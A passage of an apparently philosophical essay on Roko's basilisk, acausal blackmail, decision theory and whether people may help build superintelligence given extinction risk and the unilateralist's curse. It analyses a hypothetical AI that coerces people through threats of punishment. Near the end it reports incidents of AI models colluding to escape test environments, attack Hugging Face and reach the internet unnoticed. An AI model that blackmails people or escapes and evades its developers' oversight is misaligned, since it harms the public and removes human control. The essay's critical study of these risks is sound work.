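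Suppose, with the same numbers, that half of the people who hear the argument comply, but that they would do so whether the AI was a punisher or a bluffer. Punishing then brings in no extra help, and the AI loses 1 for each person who refused, or an average of 0.5 per person who heard the argument. That loss can be offset only if people help a real punisher more than they would help a bluffer.

Some people who still worry about the basilisk reply that a rough prediction is enough. You can expect a chess program to value its queen above a pawn without foreseeing its moves, and you might likewise expect a superintelligence to want to exist. The figures give some support to this reply, because punishment would use so few of the AI's resources that the AI would recoup them if real punishment raised the share of people who comply from 50% to about 50.5%. But an AI that would punish people and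 one that was only bluffing would both want to exist, so knowing that an AI wants to exist doesn't help anyone tell which kind it is. This objection is probably the most damaging, because it applies even to people who would give in.

This objection is weaker for people who might one day inspect the finished system, such as Ruth's future colleagues at a frontier company. But anyone who could find a threat in an AI's design before its release would also be well placed to remove it.

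### Refusing as a policy

In 2010 Yudkowsky recommended accepting every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares show why refusing might work with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information incriminating both her and her victim unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

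When the letter arrives, causal decision theory recommends paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows this, so people who follow the theory are good targets. Functional decision theory recommends refusing even after the letter arrives, because the blackmailer never writes to someone who would refuse.

The recommendation changes if the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 demanded. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and functional decision theory recommends paying. (The paper gives this rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip.) In this set-up, refusing is better only if the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the threatened damage.

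This is a problem for anyone who uses the theory to dismiss the basilisk. If the punishment is a million times as bad as giving up one's disposable income, the same calculation favours refusal only if the AI makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. People who refuse are better off in one respect with the basilisk, because the AI decides whether to punish after it has seen what people did, whereas the blackmailer's program keeps running regardless. If the AI can tell that someone would have refused whatever it did, it gains nothing by punishing them.

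People who have already heard of the basilisk sometimes fear that it is too late to adopt a policy of refusing. Soares and Fallenstein describe a relevant case in which the victim is an AI. A researcher steals the original code of an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. After the theft and before the researcher decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

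An AI that follows causal decision theory turns down the chance to rewrite itself, because it regards the researcher's prediction, which comes from the old code, as independent of anything it does now. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects to face the virus anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a mistake. The old code also determines whether the AI will rewrite itself, so a researcher who reads it can foresee the rewrite and will not release the virus. By the same reasoning, a person who resolves to refuse only after hearing of the basilisk is not too late, as long as the basilisk's model of that person is good enough to predict that resolution.

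All this rests on unfinished theory. Soares and Fallenstein say that no fully satisfactory formal version of this kind of reasoning exists. According to LessWrong, there is also no fully satisfactory formal way to define a situation free of blackmail. Nobody has shown that these theories recommend giving in.

Refusing may also fail to protect a person if the AI can't tell people apart. If 5% of people comply in the earlier example, the threat is worth 4.05 per person, and the other 95% suffer because those people complied. *Roko's basilisk* answers that if the AI can't predict whether you would refuse, its simulation is too poor a copy to count as you. That is a good answer for people whom the AI would have to simulate, but not for those still alive when the AI arrives.

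It is also hard to tell a trade from a threat. Oesterheld argues that people can cooperate with sufficiently similar agents elsewhere in the universe, without any contact, if each takes the other's values into account. Such cooperation is clearly a trade. But an AI that treats its helpers well and everyone else badly might be rewarding the helpers or punishing the others, depending on how it would have treated people if it had not wanted to influence them.

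Yudkowsky has since suggested a way to deal with demands that are merely unfair. Suppose $5 is a fair share and someone demands $6, threatening that otherwise both of you will get nothing. You would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by being greedy. This avoids having to decide exactly where trade ends and blackmail begins, though it still requires a view of what is fair.

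### Pascal's wager and the opposite AI

If some small chance of punishment remains after all these objections, the argument resembles the wager of the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who held that people should live as Christians even if they doubt that God exists. He reasoned that a Christian life requires a finite sacrifice, while the reward or punishment is infinite, so any chance that God exists justifies the sacrifice. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* uses this comparison to treat such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion.

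The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of calculation. Similarly, an AI might punish people who helped to build AI. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion, and in 2020 Roko himself said the basilisk fails for the same reason as the wager.

The reply works fully only if the opposite AI is about as likely. Let a be the chance of an AI that punishes people who refuse to help, and b the chance of an equally harsh one that punishes people who help. If your help doesn't change these chances, it reduces your risk by a − b. Defenders of the basilisk say a is larger, since an AI is more likely to welcome having been created than to resent it.

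That is plausible for an exact opposite, but there are other possibilities. Two rival AIs might each punish people who helped the other. If Ruth joined one company out of fear, a competitor might still build superintelligence first. Yudkowsky also suggested that a benevolent AI could cancel the effects of what people did under blackmail, so that no AI would have a motive to blackmail them. With so many possible AIs, it is hard to know whether a is larger than b, let alone by how much.

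If the punishment is terrible enough, though, even a tiny difference seems to matter. This leads to the problem known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks you for $5 and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to torture a vast number of people. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the number of victims until that number, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, seems to outweigh $5. Someone who reasons this way will give money to anyone who makes a large enough threat. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about what the flaw is.

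People who take the basilisk seriously reply that its probability is much higher than the mugger's, because many experts expect superintelligence. Roko once put the chance at around 1 in 500, which would be high enough to justify ordinary caution. But the arrival of superintelligence is only the first premise. Even if that were certain, premises 2 to 7 would each need a chance of about 35%, given the earlier ones, for the total to reach 1 in 500. If premise 5, about predicting the AI, has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the others stay at 35%, the total falls to about 1 in 180,000. A defender would have to explain how anyone could predict the AI well enough, and why this AI is more likely than its rivals.

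### Doubts about the standard replies

A later objection to these replies, according to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, is that ignoring blackmail doesn't help if you may already be in the simulation. Suppose that people who gave in to the argument have filled the universe with simulated people, each wondering whether to create more simulations of the same kind. You might be one of them, and your maker might punish you for deciding not to.

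To support this, the post estimates that perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks this question if the world is as it appears, but almost everyone does if the simulators have filled the universe. So your asking it favours the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 10,000.

That is not enough to make a very unlikely hypothesis likely. If it began with a chance of one in a billion, it now has a chance of one in 100,000. As the post acknowledges, the same reasoning also supports any hypothesis on which most observers share your present thought. For example, choosing a sandwich would be evidence that the universe was full of simulated people choosing sandwiches. The post's author also conceded in the comments that there is another way of counting, on which each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is you, and asking the question is then no evidence at all. The author presents the argument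 as Roko's original one, but according to *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong introduced it to LessWrong in February 2010 and Roko did not use it.

Other people who find the standard replies incomplete replace the benevolent superintelligence with one that has almost any goal, as long as existing sooner, or in more possible worlds, would help it achieve that goal. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection that an AI with human values would not torture anyone. It also removes a reason against punishment, because such an AI need not care about the suffering it causes. But an AI that cares nothing for people might well kill its helpers along with everyone else. And people who expected developers to build such an AI would have an excellent reason to stop them.

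These writers also doubt that a frightened person can commit to refusing. The standard replies describe agents who can settle their policy permanently, but someone who has worried about the basilisk for months may know that they would waver. This is a fair point about human psychology, and it weakens the advice to precommit. It does not give the AI a reason to carry out the threat, because a person who wavers is no better than anyone else at telling whether the AI would actually punish them or is bluffing.

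## What the basilisk debate says about duty

If no future AI will punish people for not helping to build it, Roko's argument gives nobody a reason to help. It is still a useful test of ideas about duty, because it makes people's duties depend on threats and on what they know. The dispute over Yudkowsky's deletion of the post also raised a question AI researchers still face, which is what to do with a frightening idea.

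### Threats and obligations

In the terms of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a robber's victim is obliged to hand over his wallet but has no obligation to. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the reason to act survives without the threat. The victim has no reason to hand over his wallet once the robber drops his gun, but a passer-by who sees a drowning child must wade in whether or not a policeman is watching. Whatever duty people who knew about existential risk in 2010 had to reduce it, they had it before Roko posted and still had it after his critics answered him.

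A defender of the argument could reply that the AI is more like a tax office than a robber. Tax offices also threaten people, but most of them would owe the tax without the threat. Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to prevent human extinction, and they may well have had a duty to help. But that duty would come from the danger to humanity, and the threat would only enforce it. The enforcement would also have to be just, and torture is an unjust penalty for underpaying even a fair tax.

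A threat also cannot turn a wrong act into a right one. If a gunman orders a bus driver to plough into a crowd, fear may reduce the blame the driver deserves, but most people would say he should refuse. So if taking the job at the frontier company would wrong the people Ruth endangered, her fear of the basilisk would at best be an excuse.

Giving in can also harm other people. On the earlier figures, the AI gains 100 for each person who complies and loses 1 for each person it punishes. If 1,000 people have heard the argument and nine comply, the AI gains 900 and loses 991 by carrying out its threat, so it is better off not making it. If a tenth person complies, the AI gains 1,000 and loses 990, so that person's compliance makes it worthwhile to threaten the other 990. Kidnapping victims could likewise complain that families who paid earlier ransoms had put them at risk. If the threat could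 work at all, the people who had heard of it might therefore have a duty to one another to refuse.

The anthropologist Beth Singler's work helps explain why the argument can still feel like a duty. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as implicit religion, in a community that derides religion. In *dont read this post* (2016), which contains an earlier abstract of the work, Singler sets aside whether the argument is valid and asks how such communities separate religious from secular thinking. The science blog Last Word On Nothing more bluntly calls the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions". But many believers think they owe God obedience because God is good or because God made them, and would owe it even if there were no hell. People would have made the basilisk, and it has no claim on their obedience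 without the punishment.

### Knowledge and liability

Roko's AI would punish only people who had known about existential risk. In the popular version, people become liable to punishment by hearing about the AI. *FOTO Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, an article in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, tells readers that they have become targets just by reading it.

What people know affects what they can be blamed for. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and walks on does something terrible. A passer-by behind a hedge who neither sees nor hears the child does nothing wrong. Both have the same general duty to rescue people when they easily can, but only the first knows that someone needs rescuing.

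Imagine a man who hears splashing and a cry from behind the hedge, guesses that a child has fallen in, and turns up his music to avoid finding out. He seems about as much to blame as the passer-by who saw the child. Looking over the hedge would have taken a few seconds, and his suspicion gave him a duty to do it. This duty has limits, since nobody has to check every pond. But an engineer who suspects that a model has failed a safety test, and deliberately avoids opening the results, is in much the same position as this man.

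The basilisk would punish neither of them, because an AI that punishes people in order to influence them has no reason to punish anyone who never learned of the threat. The safest course is therefore to stay ignorant, whereas a duty to rescue gives people a reason to find out whether anyone needs help.

The popular version also wrongly bases liability on having heard about the threatened punishment. A passer-by must act because he knows that a child is drowning, whether or not he has heard that the police fine people who don't help. Someone who has read about the fine but walks past an empty pond has failed nobody. Good evidence of existential risk and some ability to reduce it could give a person a duty to do so, but hearing about Roko's post provides neither.

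The novelist Charles Stross doubts that anyone alive now could be responsible for the AI's late arrival. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he argues that if a superintelligence grows out of a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, today's humans will have affected it only very indirectly. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child. The comparison is a little unfair, because Roko's donors supposedly foresaw the danger and she could not have. It also applies less well to an engineer who trains frontier models in 2026 than to a LessWrong reader in 2010.

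### People who help, but not enough

Roko's AI might torture the less generous half of donors but spare people who had ignored existential risk. Suppose Amy, Tom and Clara have the same income. Amy has never heard of existential risk. Tom has read about it and believes the risk is real, but spends his money on a boat. Clara gives 30% of her disposable income to reduce it. Amy's ignorance may excuse her, but Tom knew as much as Clara and did less, so a just standard can't condemn Clara and spare Tom.

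Roko's wording leaves it unclear whether the AI would punish Tom. In one sentence, the AI punishes every potential donor who knew about the risks and gave less than everything, which would include Tom. Later in the passage, life is pleasant for people who are "currently ignoring the problem", which also describes him.

If the AI punishes the less generous half of donors, not everyone can be safe. Say that ten donors give 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50% of their disposable income. The five who give 25% or less are punished. If all ten double their donations, the same five are still punished, although one of them now gives half of his disposable income. Roko also noted that donors who gave more because they feared punishment would show that the threat worked on them, which would make the AI even more likely to punish them.

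Such a rule makes sense only as a way of getting money out of people who are already willing to give. Charities do something milder when they send their most insistent letters to past donors. But no charity thinks its past donors have behaved worse than people who never gave.

Helping can create duties that bystanders don't have. If a strong swimmer sets off towards the drowning child, and everyone else stays on the bank because she has gone, she mustn't turn back halfway just because the water is cold. If she does, she may even deserve more blame than the people on the bank, because they relied on her. Similarly, a donor who promises a research group three years of funding wrongs the staff it hires if she stops after one. Clara has let nobody down in this way by giving 30%.

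Roko's strange scenario raises a reasonable question about fairness to people who already help. Suppose a flood defence costs $100,000 and ten people could each pay $10,000, but eight of them refuse. On one view, the two who are willing owe their fair share and no more. On Singer's view, they may owe $50,000 each if they can afford it, because the others' refusal does nothing to protect the people in the flood's path. The views disagree about how much the willing pair must give, but on both of them the eight behave worse, so any fair system of penalties would start with the eight.

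### Whether to tell other people

Within four hours, Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and the comments on it. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. Roko had mentioned that one person who worked at the organisation behind LessWrong, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had terrible nightmares about the idea.

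Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, but he feared that some variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to readers in knowing about it. He therefore treated it as an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true or possibly true information. The term "basilisk" for a harmful idea comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals paint a mind-destroying image on walls. Yudkowsky thought posting such ideas online was much like painting that image.

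It makes sense to keep quiet about a threat that works only on people who know about it, because hearing of it leaves them worse off. A warning that a bridge has collapsed, by contrast, lets drivers take another road. After Dinner Conversation's podcast episode *E64. "The Machine"* discusses a short story written as a letter to a friend. The writer asks for $3,000 to help create a superintelligent AI and warns that the AI may punish a refusal. As the podcast points out, the friend can no longer plead ignorance after reading the letter. If the writer believes what he says, he has done his friend a serious wrong. Another story, Sci Phi Journal's *Roko's Wager* (2022), describes believers who feel obliged to keep the news to themselves, in "a kind of reverse-evangelism".

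But Yudkowsky was too quick to say that nobody could benefit from the post. If Roko's warning about Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a superintelligence had been correct, the people working towards that goal would have needed to hear it. Roko could have written to them privately, as people who find a security flaw in a program often tell its maker before they tell the public.

The ban made matters worse. Other websites took an interest in the forbidden topic, and RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years, although its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning. The deleted discussions had been full of counterarguments, which worried readers could no longer read. In the thread *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes this is a genuine risk?*, the person who started RationalWiki's article recalled emails from LessWrong readers who knew the idea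 was silly but kept worrying about it and couldn't discuss it on the forum.

One user answered the ban with an ordinary threat to raise existential risk slightly each time a moderator deleted a post. Yudkowsky didn't give in, but he later called removing Roko's post "a huge mistake". LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

LessWrong warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual case. It does suggest that someone's duty changes once an idea is public. The author can quietly withhold the idea before then, but afterwards a conspicuous attempt to suppress it attracts attention, and frightened readers need a good rebuttal more than silence.

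### Reception and influence

Many people first heard of the argument from a 2014 Slate article, which called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The article said that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted its premises, and that some LessWrong members did. LessWrong replies that such reports had no evidence that any members did, beyond the moderators' behaviour.

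In a 2015 correction on LessWrong, Rob Bensinger explained that Roko had claimed only that this kind of AI, if built, would punish donors who hold back. Someone who accepts that claim could donate more or, like Roko, conclude that nobody should build it. Bensinger also observed that the websites describing the basilisk as a fundraising tactic never gave an example of anyone using it that way. The misreading has persisted. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents the basilisk as a choice between helping to create it and risking the consequences.

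In the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, about 21% of the 1,606 people who answered the question had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. Most who had worried did so for an hour or less, though six had worried for nine months or more. About 5% thought the argument was correct. People in this group were roughly twice as likely as other respondents to have donated to MIRI, but they gave about 5% of the money, in line with their numbers. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the community.

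A few people were more deeply distressed. Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, was preoccupied with the basilisk.

The argument has had little visible influence on what people think their duties are. According to LessWrong, later discussion mostly concerned how the moderators had handled the post. It is hard to find anyone who took a job in AI, or turned one down, because of the basilisk. People who want faster AI development usually appeal to the lives that AI could save, as Andreessen does. An exception is Michael Anissimov, once MIRI's advocacy director, who said in 2013 that it was foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. The clearest example of someone working on AI to avoid punishment is Gilfoyle, a fictional programmer in the HBO comedy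 *Silicon Valley*.

The debate may have hurt the reputation of people who worry about AI. In the 2016 survey, most respondents said such thought experiments were not dangerous. Among those who said they were, the most common reason was that the experiments make everyone involved look foolish.

After Coxon and Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone, Albert Burneko used the popular version of the basilisk in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) to attack people who give such warnings and go on building AI. Burneko argues that they treat one imagined future as fixed and react to it, when people could decide together not to allow any technology that might wipe them out. That is a fair criticism of the popular version, but it doesn't apply to Roko, who wanted people to make that sort of decision. Burneko is less convincing in dismissing current AI as autocorrect.

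### Helping AI in the hope of a reward

A gentler successor to the basilisk replaces the threat with a reward. Some people expect that within their lifetimes an AI will sort humans into the useful, the neutral and the harmful, and they suggest winning its favour early, while doing so still takes little effort. One online proposal was for a society whose members would publicly support AI and offer it services such as data storage.

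The hope of a reward creates no more of a duty than a threat does. If a company offers Ruth a large bonus, she has a reason to accept but does it no wrong by declining. The AI's reward is much less certain than the bonus. No AI has promised anything, and a powerful AI would gain nothing by repaying its early supporters. If it is kind enough to be generous anyway, it will probably be generous to everyone. It is also unclear which AI to help, since the system that ends up with power may have little in common with today's models. That system may not be grateful, either. *Roko's basilisk* cites a short story by Harlan Ellison in which a supercomputer blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills nearly everyone and torments the five survivors.

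None of this rules out a small chance of a reward, and someone might be polite to a chatbot for that reason and lose almost nothing by it. Helping to build a dangerous system is different because other people bear nearly all of the risk. Suppose that Ruth's work would give her one chance in a thousand of a reward worth ten extra lifetimes to her, and would raise the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a billion. She would gain a hundredth of a lifetime in expectation, and the added danger to her would be tiny, so self-interest would favour the work. But across 8.2 billion people, the added danger amounts to about eight expected deaths.

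## The case for a duty not to contribute: imposing risk on others

People who build superintelligence would endanger billions of others who have no part in the work. The argument for refusing to help starts from what the builders owe those people.

1. Building superintelligence under present conditions exposes everyone to a substantial risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their consent, unless they get a fair share of the benefits, there is no safer way to obtain those benefits, and whoever takes the decision is accountable to them.
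3. People have not consented, and at least one of the other conditions does not hold.
4. So building superintelligence under present conditions is wrong.

This conclusion is about the whole project. Ruth would do only a small part of the work, so whether she would act wrongly by joining also depends on how people share responsibility for what a group does. The argument also doesn't rule out building superintelligence later, if the danger becomes much smaller or better decision-makers take charge.

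### How large the risk is

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, with future systems in mind. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), he considers the risk from current models low, but says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would obey its creators. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar estimates from other prominent people in the field.

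Two surveys cover larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

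| Who | What might happen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI causes human extinction | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | By 2100, an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% if AI progresses rapidly, 2% if slowly |
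| Median AI researcher, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or something similarly bad | 5% |

Many AI researchers worry more about other things than existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed replies from 4,260 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But someone can put the chance of extinction at 2% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The replies also date from summer 2024, before much of the recent progress. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because the figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

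Sceptics may also know less about the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to study the arguments.

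Forecasting records do not settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares subject experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

The first premise can hold even if the risk is lower than Hubinger's figure. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes that when people propose a limit below which a deadly risk is of little concern, they usually choose one in 100,000 or one in a million, and hardly ever anything above one in 10,000. The median expert gives a 2% chance of catastrophe if progress is slow. If that catastrophe killed just 10% of people, and everyone was equally likely to die, each person's risk would be 0.2%, or 20 times the highest of those limits. Someone who thinks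 AI poses no substantial risk therefore has to think the typical expert's estimate is far too high. A person could hold that view, and Torres, for one, doubts the usual arguments that AI will kill everyone.

### When people may put others at risk

In 1974, Robert Nozick raised the problem of whether a right not to be killed includes a right that others not do anything with a small chance of killing you. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why the simple answers fail. If it always does, nobody may drive through a town. If rights apply only above a certain probability, a theory on which even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights offers no principled way to set that limit.

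Adding up risks and benefits is not enough either. In one of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak, but would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and ten if the gas is let out. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to place so much of the danger on one man.

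Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, and asks what could override it. Suppose a risk can override the right only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who bears it. A stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit a pedestrian the stranger might run over, but the pedestrian may benefit from an arrangement that lets everyone drive. People also trade different risks, as when you live near a factory that makes my medicine and I live near one that makes your paint.

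Such an arrangement could still be unfair. Labourers who do all the dangerous jobs might be only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while a protected class takes most of the gains. Hansson's final rule therefore allows exposing someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system that works to their advantage.

He does not require everyone's actual consent, since anyone could then veto anyone else's car or coal fire. Asking what people would agree to in an ideal discussion does not help much, because reasonable people differ in how much risk they would accept. Consent still matters where people can give it, so a mountaineer may accept a danger that nobody else may force on her.

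The second premise adds two conditions to Hansson's rule. One is that there is no safer way to get the same benefit, since a needless danger is not to anyone's advantage. The other is that whoever decides on the risk is accountable to the people it endangers. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. Someone who decides on a risk and benefits from it, while others bear most of it, has a motive to underestimate it, so the people in danger need some way to challenge the decision.

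Driving meets the conditions reasonably well. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk, but they benefit from the food that lorries deliver, and elected governments set the speed limits. Road crashes kill roughly one person in 7,000 each year, so people accept a serious risk under these conditions. Vaccination is an easier case, because the patient usually agrees to it and gets the protection, and regulators approve a vaccine only after trials.

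A nuclear reactor is harder to justify. The people who live near it have not each agreed to it, but they share in the electricity, and a regulator can shut it down. Opponents may reply that wind power is safer, or that the neighbours bear more than their share of the danger. *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, 2001) concludes that radiation standards could be fairer and better protect due process and consent.

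### Whether AI development meets the conditions

Nobody has asked the world's 8.2 billion people whether they accept a risk of extinction from AI. Paying for a chatbot does not amount to accepting that risk, and people who have never used one face it too. The public is also more divided than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 28% of people thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers in their own study.

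The benefits might be large enough for everyone to gain. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so a 10% chance of it means an expected loss of about four years per person. AI that cured most diseases could give people more than that. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that everyone very likely has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, but some people may not receive those benefits. A farmer with no shares and no access to a modern hospital faces the same danger as an investor in Anthropic, which could be valued at $2 trillion when it lists on the stock market. Governments could correct this, for instance by taxing AI companies to pay for treatment in poor countries.

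A safer approach seems possible, at least in theory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. Companies reply that they cannot do this alone. According to The Korea Times, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused by itself.

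That may be true of Anthropic, but the argument concerns the project that all the companies share. A driver in the middle of a speeding convoy may be unable to brake safely, yet the convoy as a whole could slow down. But if companies and governments, including China's, could not agree to go more slowly, the safer way would not be available, and this condition would give little reason to condemn the project.

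Accountability is the condition that AI development most clearly fails to meet. The companies decide what to train and they profit from it, while nearly everyone else bears the risk without a say. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. American federal law does not regulate AI models, so OpenAI did not need approval from any equivalent of a nuclear regulator before resuming.

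Governments do have some power, though. In June the United States used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel see a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The builders and their families also face the danger, which is some evidence that the builders are sincere, but this does not give them permission to endanger anyone else.

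### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each company judge the danger for itself would be risky even if every company cared only about the common good. When any member of a group can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

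Suppose a project is too dangerous to carry out, and ten groups are able to do it. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. In general, if N groups each have an independent chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

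| Number of groups | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

For the overall risk to stay at 10%, ten groups would each have to keep their own risk to about 1%. One person's optimism can be enough to cause widespread harm, as it was with Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

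The figure of 65% assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many mistakes, which lowers the figure. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, it would fall to 10%. But companies make a new decision with each new model. If ten groups each decided twice, and all the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 88%.

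A careful group can allow for the unilateralist's curse. If it alone thinks the project is safe, it should ask why everyone else disagrees and require stronger evidence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect agents who reason this way. But a company that waits for its rivals to agree may lose customers to them, so competition discourages such caution.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, for example by holding a vote and accepting the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

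A vote among AI companies would be less reassuring. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Many researchers who think superintelligence is too dangerous do not work at frontier companies, so the vote would leave out many of the people most likely to say no, along with nearly everyone who could die.

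*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge cases such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War that most colleagues with access presumably would not have leaked. They suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. History has a further limitation as a guide to the risks of superintelligence, because nobody would be here to study it if a past gamble had killed everyone.

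The curse can also block good projects. If ten governments each had a veto over a safe AI system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it. This is a reason to be careful about giving many parties a veto, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to take the job, because she can't block the project by declining.

### Acting on guesses

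Critics can fairly say that figures such as 10% are guesses, because there are no past cases of building superintelligence from which to estimate the risk. Axios notes that inside AI companies, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

However, uncertainty does not make a risk acceptable. Hansson points out that people rarely know exact probabilities outside games with dice and coins. He imagines checking a revolver and saying he knows it is unloaded, yet still objecting if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. People need to be more certain before they dismiss a danger when they have more to lose.

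Someone unsure whom to believe can also average the estimates. If Ruth thinks Hubinger's 10% and a risk of practically zero are equally likely to be right, she should act as if the risk were 5%.

There must be some evidence of risk, or any frightening story could justify stopping any new technology. There is some evidence for AI, although none of it shows that extinction is likely. The National reported that OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure testing space and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers noticing. Systems at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of test environments to reach the internet. These incidents at least show that developers can lose control of systems far weaker than superintelligence.

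### The risks of not building

Refusing to build AI may also lead to deaths, since people will go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone now alive will die anyway unless advanced AI prevents it, so extinction would merely bring those deaths forward.

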